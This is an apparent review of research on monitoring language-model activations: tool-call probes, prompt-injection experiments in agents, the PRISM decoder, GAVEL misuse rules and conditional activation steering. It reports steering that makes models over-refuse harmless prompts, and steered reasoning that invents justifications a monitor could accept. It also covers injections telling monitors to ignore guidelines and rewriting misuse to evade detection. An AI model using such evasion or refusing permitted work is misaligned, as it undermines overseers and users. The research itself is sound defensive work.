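Many agents now write hundreds of tokens of reasoning before they act. Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) asked in *Therefore I am. I Think* whether the choice to call a tool can be read before that reasoning begins. They used two open reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, and two collections of requests, When2Call and BFCL. Each request comes with a list of tools, which may not include a suitable one.

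A linear probe on the activation just before the first reasoning token predicted whether the model would call a tool. Its AUROC was above 0.90 in all four combinations of model and collection, and above 0.95 in three. AUROC dropped early in the reasoning, about 5% of the way through, then rose to nearly 1 by the end. The probe before the reasoning and a probe at the end made the same prediction in over 80% of cases.

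This doesn't yet show that the model had chosen whether to call a tool, because a probe could succeed just by detecting that the available tool doesn't fit the request. For example, if a user asks for a song and the only tool sets the volume, the prompt already makes "no tool" the likely outcome.

Steering gives stronger evidence that the signal matters. The researchers subtracted the mean activation for "no tool" decisions from the mean for tool calls, then added or subtracted the resulting direction during new runs. Each figure below comes from 100 examples at the strongest setting.

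| Model and collection | Tool calls suppressed | Tool calls induced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

A direction that separates true from false statements, taken from an unrelated task, changed no decisions. The tool-call direction therefore has a specific effect, though it often failed to change the models' decisions.

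The written reasoning usually changed to fit the new decision. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", Qwen3-4B without steering correctly explained that it had no tool for playing music. With steering, it noted the same problem but reasoned its way to setting the volume to 100. In another case, the unsteered model was ready to search for a hair salon in Pleasanton. When steering in the opposite direction suppressed the signal, the model noted that the user hadn't named a state and asked for more information instead.

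Two other language models classified how the reasoning had changed. For calls that steering induced in Qwen3-4B on When2Call, the two judges agreed on 58 cases. In 53 of these, the reasoning contained invented facts, default values or user intentions that supported the call. In the other five, it acknowledged an obstacle and dismissed it. The judging was not blind to which answer came from the steered run, which may have biased the judges against that answer. Where steering induced a call, the average length of the reasoning rose from 420 tokens to 735. Sometimes the reasoning grew longer but the outcome stayed the same. On a weather query about Quintana Roo, the model wrote more than three times as much and then made the same call.

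A monitor that reads only the reasoning could accept these justifications. The experiment shows that written reasoning can justify a choice imposed by steering, but it is weaker evidence about how models reason without steering. It also doesn't show that models settle on an action before they reason, because the researchers applied the direction while the model read the prompt and throughout its answer, so the steering could have changed the choice at any point.

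### What the reasoning still changes

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Window Is in the Reasoning*, measured how much remains undecided without using activations. They worked in AgentDojo, a simulated environment in which agents use banking, workplace chat, office and travel tools. They stopped each run when the agent first read an injected instruction, then reran the rest four or eight times from exactly the same state. If $p(s)$ is the share of reruns from state $s$ in which the agent obeys, and $\bar y$ is the overall share, the part of the outcome that is fixed at reading is

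$$V = \frac{\mathrm{Var}[p(s)]}{\bar y(1-\bar y)}$$

$V$ is 1 if the agent always obeys one email and never obeys the other, and 0 if it obeys both half the time. If it obeys one 80% of the time and the other 20%, the variance is 0.09 and $V$ is 0.09/0.25, or 0.36. A monitor that could only tell these two emails apart would then predict obedience with an AUROC of 0.8. The agent's choice may therefore still be partly open even when early AUROCs are as high as those of Esakkiraja and colleagues.

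For Qwen3-8B, $V$ was 0.91 without written reasoning and 0.62 with it. The researchers also cut the reasoning short at several points and had the agent continue from there. On the banking tasks, the share of the outcome already fixed rose from 0.66 at reading to 0.78 after 30% of the reasoning and 0.87 after 70%. The reasoning therefore helped determine the choice, at least in this model. Other models differed; in Gemini 2.5 Flash, $V$ was only 0.52 even without reasoning. Reasoning lowered the share of injections that Qwen3-8B obeyed from 42% to 32%, but raised it from 62% to 80% in Gemini.

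Probes did not reveal the choice before the text did, contrary to what Jia and colleagues had expected. In the first 20% of the reasoning, probes on Qwen activations did no better than a classifier that used only word frequencies. Early text is also a poor predictor, because most runs that obeyed an injection discussed it near the start, but so did nearly half of those that resisted. In one case, the first half of the reasoning mentioned neither the injected text nor a password. The agent then followed the injection and changed the password, and did so again in all four continuations from that halfway point.

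### PRISM: listing the instructions in an activation

A drift detector returns a single score, but someone investigating an alarm will want to know which instruction caused it. *PRISM* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2026) trains a decoder that turns activations into a list of instructions, including prohibitions and implied subgoals. The decoder learns only to produce this list, unlike natural language autoencoders, which describe whatever helps to rebuild an activation.

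The researchers took layer 16 activations from Qwen3.5-9B for the last 128 tokens of a response. A small trained component converted them into inputs for a second copy of the model, which had its own trainable additions and wrote the list. The copy never received the prompt or the response as text.

Training used about 280,000 prompts, none of them attacks. Qwen itself had listed the instructions in each prompt, and a human check of 180 items found 176 correct. PRISM first learned to reproduce these lists. It then wrote several candidate lists for each example, a judge model scored them, and further training favoured the lists with higher scores:

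$$\text{score} = \text{coverage} - 0.4 \times \text{hallucination} - \text{length penalty}$$

Coverage is the share of the prompt's instructions that the list recovers. Hallucination is the share of the list's items that nothing in the prompt or response supports. The length penalty applies to lists that are far too long or too short.

Suppose a model is told to summarise an email, use at most 50 words and omit prices, and an injection adds an instruction to forward an invoice. A list with "summarise the email", "forward an invoice" and "write in French" recovers two of the four instructions, so coverage is 0.5. One of its three items is unsupported, so hallucination is 0.33 and the score is about 0.37. A list with only the three legitimate instructions would score 0.75 despite omitting the injected one, so the researchers also measured how often PRISM recovered the malicious instructions.

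PRISM was tested on 1,000 prompts of kinds it was not trained on and compared with GPT-5.5, which read only the response text.

| Test prompts | PRISM: coverage | GPT-5.5: coverage | PRISM: hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary requests | 97.7% | 91.9% | 0.2% |
| Role, style and format constraints | 76.1% | 44.4% | 2.2% |
| Hidden objectives | 64.6% | 46.1% | 0.8% |
| Injected instructions | 68.5% | 53.6% | 4.8% |

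PRISM recovered 84.4% of the malicious instructions in the prompts with hidden objectives, but only 67.6% of those in the injection prompts. On nearly 25,000 examples from three public collections of injections, its overall coverage was 77.2%.

The reported hallucination rates are too low because the judge did not penalise wrong details. If the prompt sets a limit of 50 words and PRISM reports 100, the item counts as supported because the prompt contains a length limit. This matters for a gate, which may need the right recipient or account number. When GPT-5.5 judged the same lists, the average hallucination rate rose from 2.0% to 5.1%, and coverage fell from 76.7% to 73.5%.

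PRISM lists the instructions a model represents, whether or not the model follows them, which is a larger problem for gating. Its training labels came from the prompts, so they record only what the model was told to do. Qwen3.5-9B refused all 1,500 harmful requests in one collection, yet PRISM recovered 61.5% of the malicious instructions from activations recorded during the refusals. The main security tests included only cases in which the model obeyed, so they don't show whether PRISM can distinguish instructions the model follows from those it only represents.

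Some of the information comes directly from the prompt, which response tokens can still attend to. When Gressel and colleagues blocked that attention while recording the activations, coverage fell from 76.7% to 53.8%. They propose labelling each instruction by whether the model followed it, and a monitor of execution would need those labels. They also warn that the same decoder could extract a company's confidential instructions or a user's private task.

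### Where a gate could still prevent the action

The drift detector can act earliest because it needs no generated text and can finish before the agent starts its answer. It does require two extra passes through the model. It is weaker as a gate because it also reacts to instructions the agent would ignore. Qwen3-8B with reasoning obeyed 32% of injections, so a gate that stopped it at every injection would do so unnecessarily about twice for each time it prevented something. The unnecessary stops may be acceptable if the gate only withholds the tools for sending and forwarding, since the user would still get the summary.

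Jia and colleagues suggest that a gate could restate the user's request or point out the conflict while the agent reasons, but they did not test this. They tested a monitor that samples four continuations from an unfinished piece of reasoning and has GPT-5 judge the tool calls in them. Its AUROC came within 0.01–0.04 of their estimate of the best any monitor could achieve from the same reasoning. Each check requires four extra runs of the agent, and simulating several steps requires a sandboxed copy of the environment so that the test calls have no real effect.

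PRISM could, in principle, list an instruction that the user never gave. But it works on the response, and its coverage fell to 52.8% when it read only 16 tokens instead of 128, so a short tool call could be complete before PRISM had enough to read. A gate would also need a separate check for whether the agent was going to follow the instruction.

The last chance to stop a call comes after the agent has written it but before the software runs it. At this stage, GPT-5 and Claude could tell planted calls from requested ones with an AUROC of 0.97–1.00, using only text. An application can hold the call until the check is finished, which answers Jia and colleagues' objection that such a check leaves no time to intervene. The check would then block the invoice even if the agent had fully committed to sending it.

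It is uncertain whether reading activations would improve this final check. Developers could train a probe on correct and incorrect tool calls from ordinary use, which are much easier to collect than attacks. *Do Benign-Trained Hidden-State Probes Detect Tool Errors Under Adversarial Conditions?* (2026) calls it an open question whether such a probe would still recognise a wrong call caused by an injection.

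## GAVEL: rules written over detected operations

Few kinds of misuse come down to one property that a single probe could detect. Whether an instruction to forward an invoice is harmful, for example, depends on who gave it and where the invoice is going. GAVEL, which Rozenfeld and colleagues published in January 2026, breaks misuse into smaller parts called "cognitive elements", such as threatening someone or telling the user to click on something. It uses a single detector for 23 of these elements and combines them in rules with AND, OR and NOT. One rule defines a scam that impersonates the tax authority as a threat combined with the subject of taxes.

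The idea comes from computer security, where defenders share rules for tools such as Snort, which looks for suspicious network traffic. A rule is a line of text, so one organisation can write it and others can check, correct and reuse it. SC Media's *New AI security approach analyzes model internals* (2026) reported that the method was on the programme of the security conference Black Hat USA 2026 and that the goal was an open collection of elements and rules.

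The elements fall into four groups:

- **Directives to the user:** buy, click or enter, download or install, go somewhere, grant or approve, provide, send or transfer.
- **Tasks:** create content, build trust, write database queries in the language SQL.
- **Behaviours:** engage emotionally, threaten, spread hate speech, masquerade as human, flatter or agree excessively, promote conspiracies.
- **Topics:** taxation, incorrect SQL, electoral politics, personal information, payment tools, LGBTQ+ people, ethnic or racial identity.

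Sixteen of these are operations, and seven are topics. Each of the nine published rules requires at least one operation, so none can fire on topics alone. This requirement is meant to avoid the error of the monitors that mistake a discussion of ethnic cultures for hate speech.

### Training the detector

Rozenfeld and colleagues built the detector in four steps, here with the settings for Mistral-7B, the open model in their main experiments:

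1. GPT-4.1 wrote 300 short texts for each element. A typical example for threatening is "You will regret this unless you pay me."
2. Mistral received each text with an instruction to think about the element while revising it. The researchers recorded activations at every token of the revision that Mistral wrote.
3. For each token, they took the attention outputs of layers 13 to 26 and joined them end to end. With 14 layers and 4,096 numbers per layer, that makes 57,344 numbers.
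4. They trained a small recurrent network, which reads five tokens at a time in order, to predict the element. It gives every element its own probability, so several can be high at once.

The revision step matters because it makes the model write a threat rather than only read one. The detector was less accurate when the sentences were run through the model without an instruction, or when the instruction asked for a revision without naming the element. Because of the instruction, the detector may partly recognise a model that has been told to think about threats. That can't be all it recognises, because it also works on conversations that contain no such instruction.

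The finished system caught 95.5% of misuse on average when it used attention outputs, compared with 82.3% when it used activations from inside the MLP. More than half of that gap comes from racist content, where it caught 100% with attention outputs and 31% with MLP activations.

Each training example has exactly one label, although a real sentence can build trust and engage emotionally at the same time. This was not a serious obstacle, since some tokens had more than one active element in 54% of the malicious conversations that GAVEL detected. The lack of ordinary text in the training data is more worrying. Every example contains one of the 23 elements, so the network never learns what a token with none of them looks like. Rozenfeld and colleagues consider this an advantage because nobody has to collect harmless data for training, but it means that only the thresholds separate the elements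 from everything else people talk about. The researchers set these thresholds using some of their misuse conversations and 20 checked dialogues for each element.

### A scam email and a password notice

While the model answers, GAVEL keeps a presence vector, a list with a 1 for each element that has passed its threshold somewhere in a window of tokens and a 0 for each that has not. In most of the experiments, the window covered the whole conversation. A rule is a logical formula over this list, paired with an action. The formula for phishing, which means tricking people into giving up information or opening malicious links, is

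$$\text{create content} \land (\text{click} \lor \text{provide} \lor \text{personal information})$$

Suppose a user asks for an email from a delivery company, and the model writes, "Your parcel is waiting. Click here and enter your card number to release it." As the email begins, the detector should register content creation. The presence vector, which lists the four elements in the formula's order, is then (1, 0, 0, 0), and the formula is false. At "Click here" the vector becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), which makes the formula true, and the rule fires before the email asks for a card number.

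Now suppose a bank uses the same model to write its notices: "You asked to reset your password. Click the link below within 30 minutes." If the detector works as intended, the vector again becomes (1, 1, 0, 0), and the rule fires at the same word. The formula has no element for the two things that distinguish the emails, which are whether the sender is genuine and where the link leads. Adding an element for deception might help, but deception is hard to detect reliably. A scammer could also copy the bank's notice word for word and change only the link, and then any difference would have to come from the rest of the conversation.

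The formula also covers text that isn't phishing. A CV, for example, satisfies the rule because it is created content that includes personal information, even though it doesn't tell anyone to do anything. This may be an oversight. Rozenfeld and colleagues' readable version of the rule treats personal information as a directive, presumably an instruction to hand it over, but their list of elements defines it as a topic. The readable version also has "grant" where the formula has "provide".

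The elections rule is broader still:

$$\text{create content} \land \text{electoral politics}$$

The rule is meant to detect propaganda, but a teacher's handout on how postal voting works would also satisfy it, because the rule has no element for bias, falsehood or an attempt to persuade. It makes sense as a company policy against writing anything about elections.

The researchers gave GPT-4 the definitions behind GAVEL's rules and asked it to classify conversations from the text. It flagged 30% of the harmless conversations about elections, but none without the definitions. GAVEL flagged only 1–2% of the same kind of conversation, so its detector probably responds to something narrower than the definitions describe. That means fewer false alarms here, but it weakens the claim that anyone can audit a safeguard by reading its rules. Although the formula is easy to read, the meaning of "create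 content" depends on 300 sentences and a trained network.

A long window can also make a rule fire on unrelated requests. If a user asks for a poem about lilies and, an hour later, asks who won an election, the conversation contains both content creation and electoral politics. The elections rule could fire even though the model created nothing about an election. A shorter window would prevent this but could miss a romance scam, in which the scammer builds trust long before mentioning money. Rozenfeld and colleagues leave better windows to future work.

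GAVEL makes such mistakes easier to diagnose than a single score would. It shows which elements satisfied the rule and at which tokens, so a reviewer could see that the poem and the election were unrelated. The model's owner could then change the rule without retraining the detector, as long as the new rule uses existing elements.

### Nine kinds of misuse

The main test covers nine categories of misuse. For each category, GPT-4.1 wrote 150 conversations with misuse and 500 harmless ones on closely related subjects, and GPT-5 checked them. Each conversation has 7–18 exchanges, because some misuse only emerges over several turns. The researchers used 50 of the misuse conversations in each category to set thresholds and the other 100 for testing.

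The most informative comparison is with a classifier that Rozenfeld and colleagues trained on activations to recognise the nine categories without elements or rules. Each pair of figures in the table gives the share of misuse caught and the share of similar harmless conversations flagged.

| Misuse | Rule | GAVEL | Category classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Create content AND (click OR provide OR personal information) | 95% / 0% | 100% / 35% |
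| Attacks on databases | Write SQL AND incorrect SQL | 89% / 0% | 99% / 3% |
| Reinforcing delusions | Conspiracies AND (engage emotionally OR masquerade as human OR flatter) | 90% / 0% | 95% / 7% |
| Anti-LGBTQ content | Create content AND LGBTQ+ AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 100% / 0% | 100% / 3% |
| Election propaganda | Create content AND electoral politics | 99% / 2% | 62% / 12% |
| Racist content | Create content AND ethnic identity AND (threaten OR hate speech) | 99% / 0% | 93% / 2% |
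| Tax scam | Threaten AND taxation | 86% / 2% | 100% / 1% |
| Romance scam | Engage emotionally AND (any directive OR payment tools) AND (build trust OR masquerade as human) | 100% / 0% | 97% / 0% |
| Online shopping scam | Personal information AND payment tools AND any directive | 90% / 0% | 79% / 0% |

Most of GAVEL's advantage comes from phishing and elections. In the other seven categories, the simpler classifier caught slightly more misuse on average (95% against 93%), but it flagged about 2% of the harmless conversations, compared with 0.3% for GAVEL. Since dangerous conversations are rare in real traffic, having fewer false alarms matters more than detecting two percentage points more misuse. In the tax scam category, however, the classifier caught more misuse and also raised fewer false alarms.

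To calculate AUROC, the researchers need a score that varies continuously, not just a rule that fires or doesn't. For a rule that requires $k$ elements with probabilities $P(c_1), \dots, P(c_k)$, they use the geometric mean:

$$S = \big(P(c_1) \times \dots \times P(c_k)\big)^{1/k}$$

Probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.01 give a score of 0.20, while their ordinary average is 0.60. One missing element therefore lowers the score sharply, much as it would make an AND false. GAVEL's average AUROC on this score was 0.99, against 0.97 for the category classifier.

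The false positive rates are less certain than the table suggests. For the online shopping scam, Rozenfeld and colleagues report a rate of 0% in the main results, 4% in the comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in the comparison of attention outputs with MLP activations. This rule might be unstable because a genuine shop assistant who asks a customer for an address and a card number meets all of its conditions.

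### Other baselines and ordinary conversations

The researchers also compared GAVEL with existing safeguards. Meta's Llama Guard 4, Google's Perspective and OpenAI's moderation service examine text. JBShield and conditional activation steering work on activations, while circuit breakers and RepBending change the model's training. The final column shows false alarms on UltraChat, a public collection of assistant conversations that were not written for these nine categories.

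| Method | Misuse caught | False alarms, similar conversations | False alarms, UltraChat |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAVEL | 94% | 0.4% | 8.8% |
| Category classifier | 91% | 7% | 3% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 79% | 3% | 1% |
| Conditional activation steering | 79% | 60% | 2% |
| RepBending | 77% | 2% | 0% |
| Circuit breakers | 44% | 6% | 0% |
| OpenAI moderation | 40% | 0% | 0% |
| JBShield | 28% | 1% | 1% |
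| Perspective | 13% | 2% | 5% |

Several of these methods were at a disadvantage. OpenAI's service caught 99–100% of the racist and anti-LGBTQ content but almost none of the scams, propaganda or delusional conversations. Those probably fall outside what it is meant to moderate, whereas GAVEL had a rule for each. Circuit breakers and RepBending are not detectors, so the researchers asked the modified models to repeat a harmful prompt and counted a refusal as a detection. They used only the detection step of conditional activation steering, and its threshold was clearly a poor fit. On the shopping scam, the method had an AUROC of 0.94 but flagged 96% of the harmless conversations.

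On UltraChat, GAVEL did worst, raising nearly three times as many false alarms as the category classifier. It had easily beaten that classifier on the harmless conversations from GPT-4.1. The broad rules are a likely cause. Four of the nine require content creation, and people often ask assistants to write things, so one more element is enough to trigger the phishing or elections rule. The lack of ordinary text in training may also contribute. GAVEL raised far fewer false alarms on DialogSum, a collection of everyday dialogues.

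The 500 harmless conversations in each category of the main test are difficult in one respect, because they share a subject with the misuse. But the same model generated both, and the researchers designed the harmless conversations as counterexamples to misuse they had already defined, whereas real users produce combinations that nobody planned for.

### Disguised misuse

On undisguised conversations, GAVEL and GPT-4, which read the text with the definitions, each caught 94% of the misuse on average. Without the definitions, GPT-4 caught 92% and flagged almost no harmless conversations. GAVEL detected more misuse than GPT-4 when Rozenfeld and colleagues disguised it in three ways. The table gives the average share caught over the nine categories, with GPT-4 again using the definitions.

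| Conversation | GAVEL | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Undisguised | 94% | 94% |
| Harmful text scattered among unrelated harmless text | 94% | 23% |
| Injected instructions telling a monitor to ignore its guidelines | 94% | 56% |
| Rewritten to achieve the goal without detection | 95% | 84% |

Scattering the harmful text assumes an attacker who can automatically strip out the harmless parts before sending the result to a victim. This attack barely affects GAVEL because the presence vector retains an element once it has appeared, however much harmless text follows. But the same property should make long harmless conversations more likely to trigger a rule by accident. The researchers report only detection rates for these attacks, not false alarm rates. GPT-4 might have coped better with the padding if it had examined each conversation in short pieces. It also dates from 2023, so its scores are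 weak evidence of how a current model would perform in the same role.

GAVEL resists injected instructions because its small network only maps numbers to probabilities. GPT-4, by contrast, follows instructions, so text in a conversation can redirect it.

None of these attacks used knowledge of GAVEL's rules. An attacker who had read the tax-scam rule could replace the threat with a promised refund: "You are owed £340. Enter your card number to claim it." The tax rule would not fire because this message involves taxation but no threat, although the phishing or shopping rule might catch it. GAVEL's detection of tax scams fell from 86% to 71% in the rewritten conversations, where the instructions asked for subtler language, while GPT-4 caught 91%. Toned-down threats would explain the drop. Rozenfeld and colleagues acknowledge that someone might cause harm without activating the expected elements,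 but argue that this is difficult because a scam is weaker without its threats. That is plausible only for tax scams that rely on fear, since others appeal to greed. Publishing the rules would help defenders repair such gaps, but it would also help attackers find them.

### Covert marketing in medical advice

An additional test is closer to the problem of concealed interests in persuasion. A model pretends to offer neutral medical advice while promoting a particular service. Rozenfeld and colleagues created new elements for this case and wrote the rule

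$$\text{healthcare} \land (\text{deceptive} \lor \text{promoting}) \land (\text{build trust} \lor \text{role-play})$$

GAVEL caught 73% of 250 deceptive conversations and wrongly flagged 1% of 100 harmless ones. GPT-4 caught 24% and flagged no harmless ones. The researchers attribute the gap to the helpful, authoritative tone of the advice, which gives a text moderator little to object to.

The rule does not require deception, however, because it accepts "promoting" as an alternative to "deceptive". A clinic's own chatbot that openly recommends the clinic's services in a reassuring way would satisfy it. A fair test of whether GAVEL detects the hidden interest would need to include harmless conversations with such open promotion. Without them, the 73% may mostly measure how well GAVEL detects promotion in a medical setting, which could still be useful to a hospital that wants no promotion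 at all. The false positive rate is also imprecise. The reported 1% is one error in 100 conversations, so the true rate could easily be several times higher.

### Other languages, models and datasets

The elements transferred well to other languages, although all the training sentences were in English. Rozenfeld and colleagues tested four of the nine categories, and GAVEL caught 84–92% of the misuse in English, 90–98% in Spanish and 83–96% in Mandarin, with false positive rates of at most 2%. The detector therefore can't depend on particular English words, but it could still depend on topics, since translation preserves topics as well as it preserves operations.

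The same sentences and rules also worked with Llama, Qwen and Gemma models of 4 to 8 billion parameters, although individual elements were noisier in some of the smaller or weaker ones. A detector trained on Mistral's activations would not work on another model, so each model's owner has to collect new activations and train a new detector. Organisations can still share the sentences and rules, which makes sharing easier than with an ordinary probe, whose weights only work in the model it was trained on.

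To test whether GAVEL can cover new subjects without much manual work, the researchers built a tool that writes the elements, example sentences and rules from a description. The resulting rules caught 76% of the phishing cases, 97% of the political ones and 91–98% of two kinds of hate speech in samples from three existing safety datasets. These figures are hard to interpret without false positive rates, because a rule that fires on everything would score 100%. The phishing result is still informative because it is well below the 95% in the main test, where the researchers chose the rule by hand and GPT-4.1 wrote both the training sentences and the test conversations.

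That shared origin probably inflates the main results. GPT-4.1 may express a threat or build trust in much the same way each time it is asked to, and the detector can rely on this regularity. The test was also easier than real use would be, because the people who wrote the rules knew what misuse it would contain.

During training, Mistral wrote the revised sentences itself, but GPT-4.1 wrote both sides of the test conversations, which Mistral then processed. The tests therefore support the claim that Mistral's activations contain enough information to recognise misuse in a transcript. Rozenfeld and colleagues make the broader claim that monitoring activations reveals what a model is doing, whereas text shows only its output. The tests did not check this on text that Mistral wrote itself, and the tests of the persuasion probes had the same limitation.

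### From a rule to an action

GAVEL is fast enough to run on every token. Mistral took 31.8 milliseconds to produce a token on the researchers' graphics card, and the detector added 0.21 milliseconds, or less than 1%. The detector used about 150 megabytes of memory. An operator could therefore check the rules while the model is answering and intervene before the answer is complete.

What happens after a rule fires remains untested. In the examples in Rozenfeld and colleagues' conference slides, some rules send an alert and others steer or stop the model. Choosing an action for each rule would help with the broad rules, since an operator could log the bank's password notice instead of blocking it.

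A gate also has to act in time, and counting how many conversations a rule catches doesn't measure that. In the parcel scam, the phishing rule could fire at "Click here", when the user already has half the email. An application could prevent this by holding back each answer until it is complete, but users would have to wait. In a romance scam, the rule may not be complete until the first request for money, after weeks of messages have already manipulated the victim.

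Steering has another problem when a rule combines several elements, because someone has to decide which one to suppress. In a tax scam, steering the model away from threatening would make the rule false, but the model might still politely ask the victim to pay.

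## Conditional activation steering: intervening only when a condition is detected

An operator can give every rule the same response, a refusal, to avoid deciding which element to suppress when a rule fires. Researchers can induce refusals by adding a refusal vector, which moves activations towards those of a model that is declining a request. But plain steering adds the vector on every input. When Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024) did this to a small Qwen chat model in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, the model refused all the harmful prompts in their test and 96% of the harmless ones. Asked to name two countries that use the euro, it replied that it could not provide the information.

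Their method, conditional activation steering or CAST, adds the refusal vector only if the activations on the prompt pass a test.

### Two vectors and a threshold

CAST uses a behaviour vector $v$, which induces refusal, and a condition vector $c$, which helps identify the prompts the model should refuse. To get the behaviour vector, Lee and colleagues combined 100 ordinary instructions with typical openings of refusals ("Sorry I can't") and of compliant answers ("Sure! Let me"), and recorded the activations on those openings. For the condition "harmful", they had a language model write 4,050 harmful prompts, matched each with a harmless instruction from Alpaca, and averaged the activations over each whole prompt. For both vectors, they took the direction at each layer along which the pooled activations vary most.

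The intervention is

$$h' = h + f\big(\mathrm{sim}(h, \mathrm{proj}_c h)\big)\cdot \alpha \cdot v, \qquad \mathrm{proj}_c h = \frac{c \cdot h}{c \cdot c}\,c$$

The projection is the part of the activation that lies along the condition vector. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between the activation and this projection. $f$ is 1 if the similarity exceeds a threshold $\theta$ and 0 otherwise.

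Suppose each activation has two numbers, the condition vector is (3, 4) and the threshold is 0.8. A request for a phishing email gives the activation (4, 3). Its projection onto the condition vector is (2.88, 3.84), and the similarity between the activation and its projection is 0.96. This is above the threshold, so CAST steers the model. At a later layer, where the activation is (1, 2), it adds 1.5 times the behaviour vector (2, −1) and gets (4, 0.5). The question about the euro gives (5, 0) at the first layer. Its similarity is 0.6, below the threshold, so CAST adds nothing and the model answers as usual.

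By this formula, the activation (−4, −3) would also score 0.96, because the similarity between an activation and its own projection is always positive. The score measures how closely an activation aligns with the condition vector or its exact opposite. Lee and colleagues then search for the layer, the threshold and the side of the threshold, above or below, that together best separate the training prompts. For Hermes 2 Pro, a chat model built on Llama 3, the best rule found was to refuse when the similarity at layer 7 was below 0.048, so a high score on the "harmful" vector doesn't necessarily mean that a prompt is harmful.

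### Refusal rates in seven models

Lee and colleagues tested CAST on 450 new harmful prompts from SORRY-Bench, a collection of requests that models should refuse, and 500 new harmless instructions from Alpaca. Each pair of figures gives the shares of harmful and harmless prompts refused, in that order.

| Model | No steering | Vector on every prompt | CAST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 1.8B | 45.8% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 96.4% | 90.7% / 2.2% |
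| Danube 3 Chat 4B | 46.2% / 0.6% | 77.1% / 46.0% | 69.8% / 1.8% |
| OLMo SFT 7B | 53.1% / 5.2% | 93.3% / 89.6% | 86.2% / 6.0% |
| Zephyr Beta 7B | 35.8% / 0.2% | 99.3% / 94.8% | 88.2% / 6.8% |
| Hermes 2 Pro 8B | 19.3% / 1.0% | 98.0% / 91.8% | 83.3% / 2.4% |
| NeuralDaredevil 8B | 25.8% / 2.4% | 99.1% / 98.6% | 83.3% / 3.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 Chat 32B | 80.7% / 3.0% | 84.4% / 80.6% | 86.7% / 3.2% |

The condition removed almost all the unwanted refusals and kept most of the wanted ones. Steering with the condition still raised the refusal rate on harmless prompts by 0.2 to 6.6 percentage points. Lee and colleagues chose the thresholds on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, so the thresholds don't reflect how rare harmful requests are in real traffic.

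The reported refusal rates on harmful prompts are probably overstated, both with and without steering. The researchers counted an answer as a refusal if a classifier labelled it as one or if it contained any of a list of expressions, including "illegal", "consequences" and "sorry". An answer that explained how to commit a crime and added that it was illegal would therefore count as a refusal.

The harmless prompts were also easy to tell from the harmful ones, since a question about the euro has little in common with a request for misogynistic insults. In Rozenfeld and colleagues' comparison, CAST's detection step, with a poorly fitting threshold, wrongly flagged 60% of harmless conversations about related subjects. *PatchBench* (Canesse, Le Bail and colleagues, 2026) tests such cases. It starts from harmful prompts that models had answered and pairs each one with ten generated harmless prompts,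 five with the same structure and five that reuse its alarming words. In tests of four steering methods, including CAST, models could severely over-refuse these harmless prompts while their scores on MMLU, a general knowledge exam, barely changed, so a good MMLU score is poor evidence that a gate doesn't interfere with legitimate use.

### Combining conditions

Lee and colleagues also made condition vectors for five narrower categories: sexual content, legal opinions, hate speech, crime planning and health consultations. GPT-4o rewrote Alpaca instructions to fit each category while keeping their form. "Write three adjectives that describe a day" became "Write three actions for a heist" for crime planning and "Write three aspects of copyright law" for legal opinions. This keeps sentence structure out of the vectors, but leaves subject matter as the main difference between the prompts. Someone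 can list aspects of copyright law without giving a legal opinion, so the "legal opinion" condition is closer to a topic than to an operation.

Conditions combine by changing when $f$ equals 1. Suppose a prompt scores 0.7 for law and 0.2 for health, and both thresholds are 0.5:

- **Law OR health** passes, because one test is enough.
- **NOT health** passes, because NOT reverses the comparison and 0.2 is below the threshold.
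- **Law AND health** fails, because both tests would have to pass.

Lee and colleagues demonstrate OR and NOT. They do not test AND, which every GAVEL rule depends on, though it would need only a small change to $f$.

The NOT operator is useful for a specialised assistant. A rule to refuse everything except health questions doesn't need a list of forbidden subjects, and such rules also worked on four categories absent from training, including gambling and malware. They worked better when the permitted category was very different from the others. Restricting a model to hate speech blocked other requests more effectively than restricting it to legal opinions, although the legal restriction is more useful.

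An operator can also subtract the behaviour vector to remove refusals in a chosen category. When Lee and colleagues combined rules that removed refusals with rules that added them, the added refusals generally became less reliable.

### What a check on the prompt misses

CAST checks its condition once, while the model processes the prompt. If the condition is met, CAST adds the behaviour vector at every later token. This takes little compute and can stop a harmful answer before its first word. But because CAST checks only the prompt, it can't detect an operation that begins during the answer.

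CAST would have missed Claude 3.5 Haiku's mistake with the hidden word "bomb", because it would have checked only once, before the features for making a bomb became active. It would also miss a deceptive answer to an honest-looking request if the deception came from something the model worked out while answering. In Jia and colleagues' experiments with agents, the reasoning that followed an injected instruction still changed whether some models obeyed it.

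An application could repeat the check whenever a new message or tool result arrives. The gate could then use what the model had already written, but it still couldn't interrupt an answer in progress. A false alarm also affects the whole answer, because CAST keeps steering even if the following tokens are plainly harmless.

### GAPS: choosing what to steer at each token

Later methods check again as the model writes. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) describes DSAS, which uses a probe to set the strength of steering according to how strongly the probe detects the unwanted behaviour. The paper reports that DSAS reduces toxic language more effectively than CAST. *Steering When Necessary* (2025) describes a system that can also go back and regenerate text when its classifiers detect a problem. Regenerating the text helps only if the user hasn't seen it yet.

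These methods decide when to steer, but once they do, they change every number in the activation. Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues (2026), in *GAPS*, published in September 2026, add two gates that decide which numbers to change:

1. A fixed gate keeps only the dimensions, or positions in the activation, that distinguish unwanted text from acceptable text. For each dimension, the researchers compute the AUROC of that single number as a detector. They keep the dimension if its AUROC differs from 0.5 by more than seven times the variation expected by chance.
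2. A changing gate compares the current value in each dimension with the values typical of unwanted and acceptable text, which it models as two bell curves. It permits steering in that dimension only if the value fits the unwanted curve better.

At token $t$, the full update is

$$h_t' = h_t + \alpha\, g(h_t)\,\big(m^{\text{sep}} \odot m^{\text{post}}(h_t)\big) \odot v$$

Here $g$ is the gate from CAST or DSAS. Fereidouni and colleagues evaluate it at every token, which the original CAST does not do. The masks $m^{\text{sep}}$ and $m^{\text{post}}$ contain a 1 for each dimension that passes the corresponding gate and a 0 for the others, and $\odot$ is elementwise multiplication.

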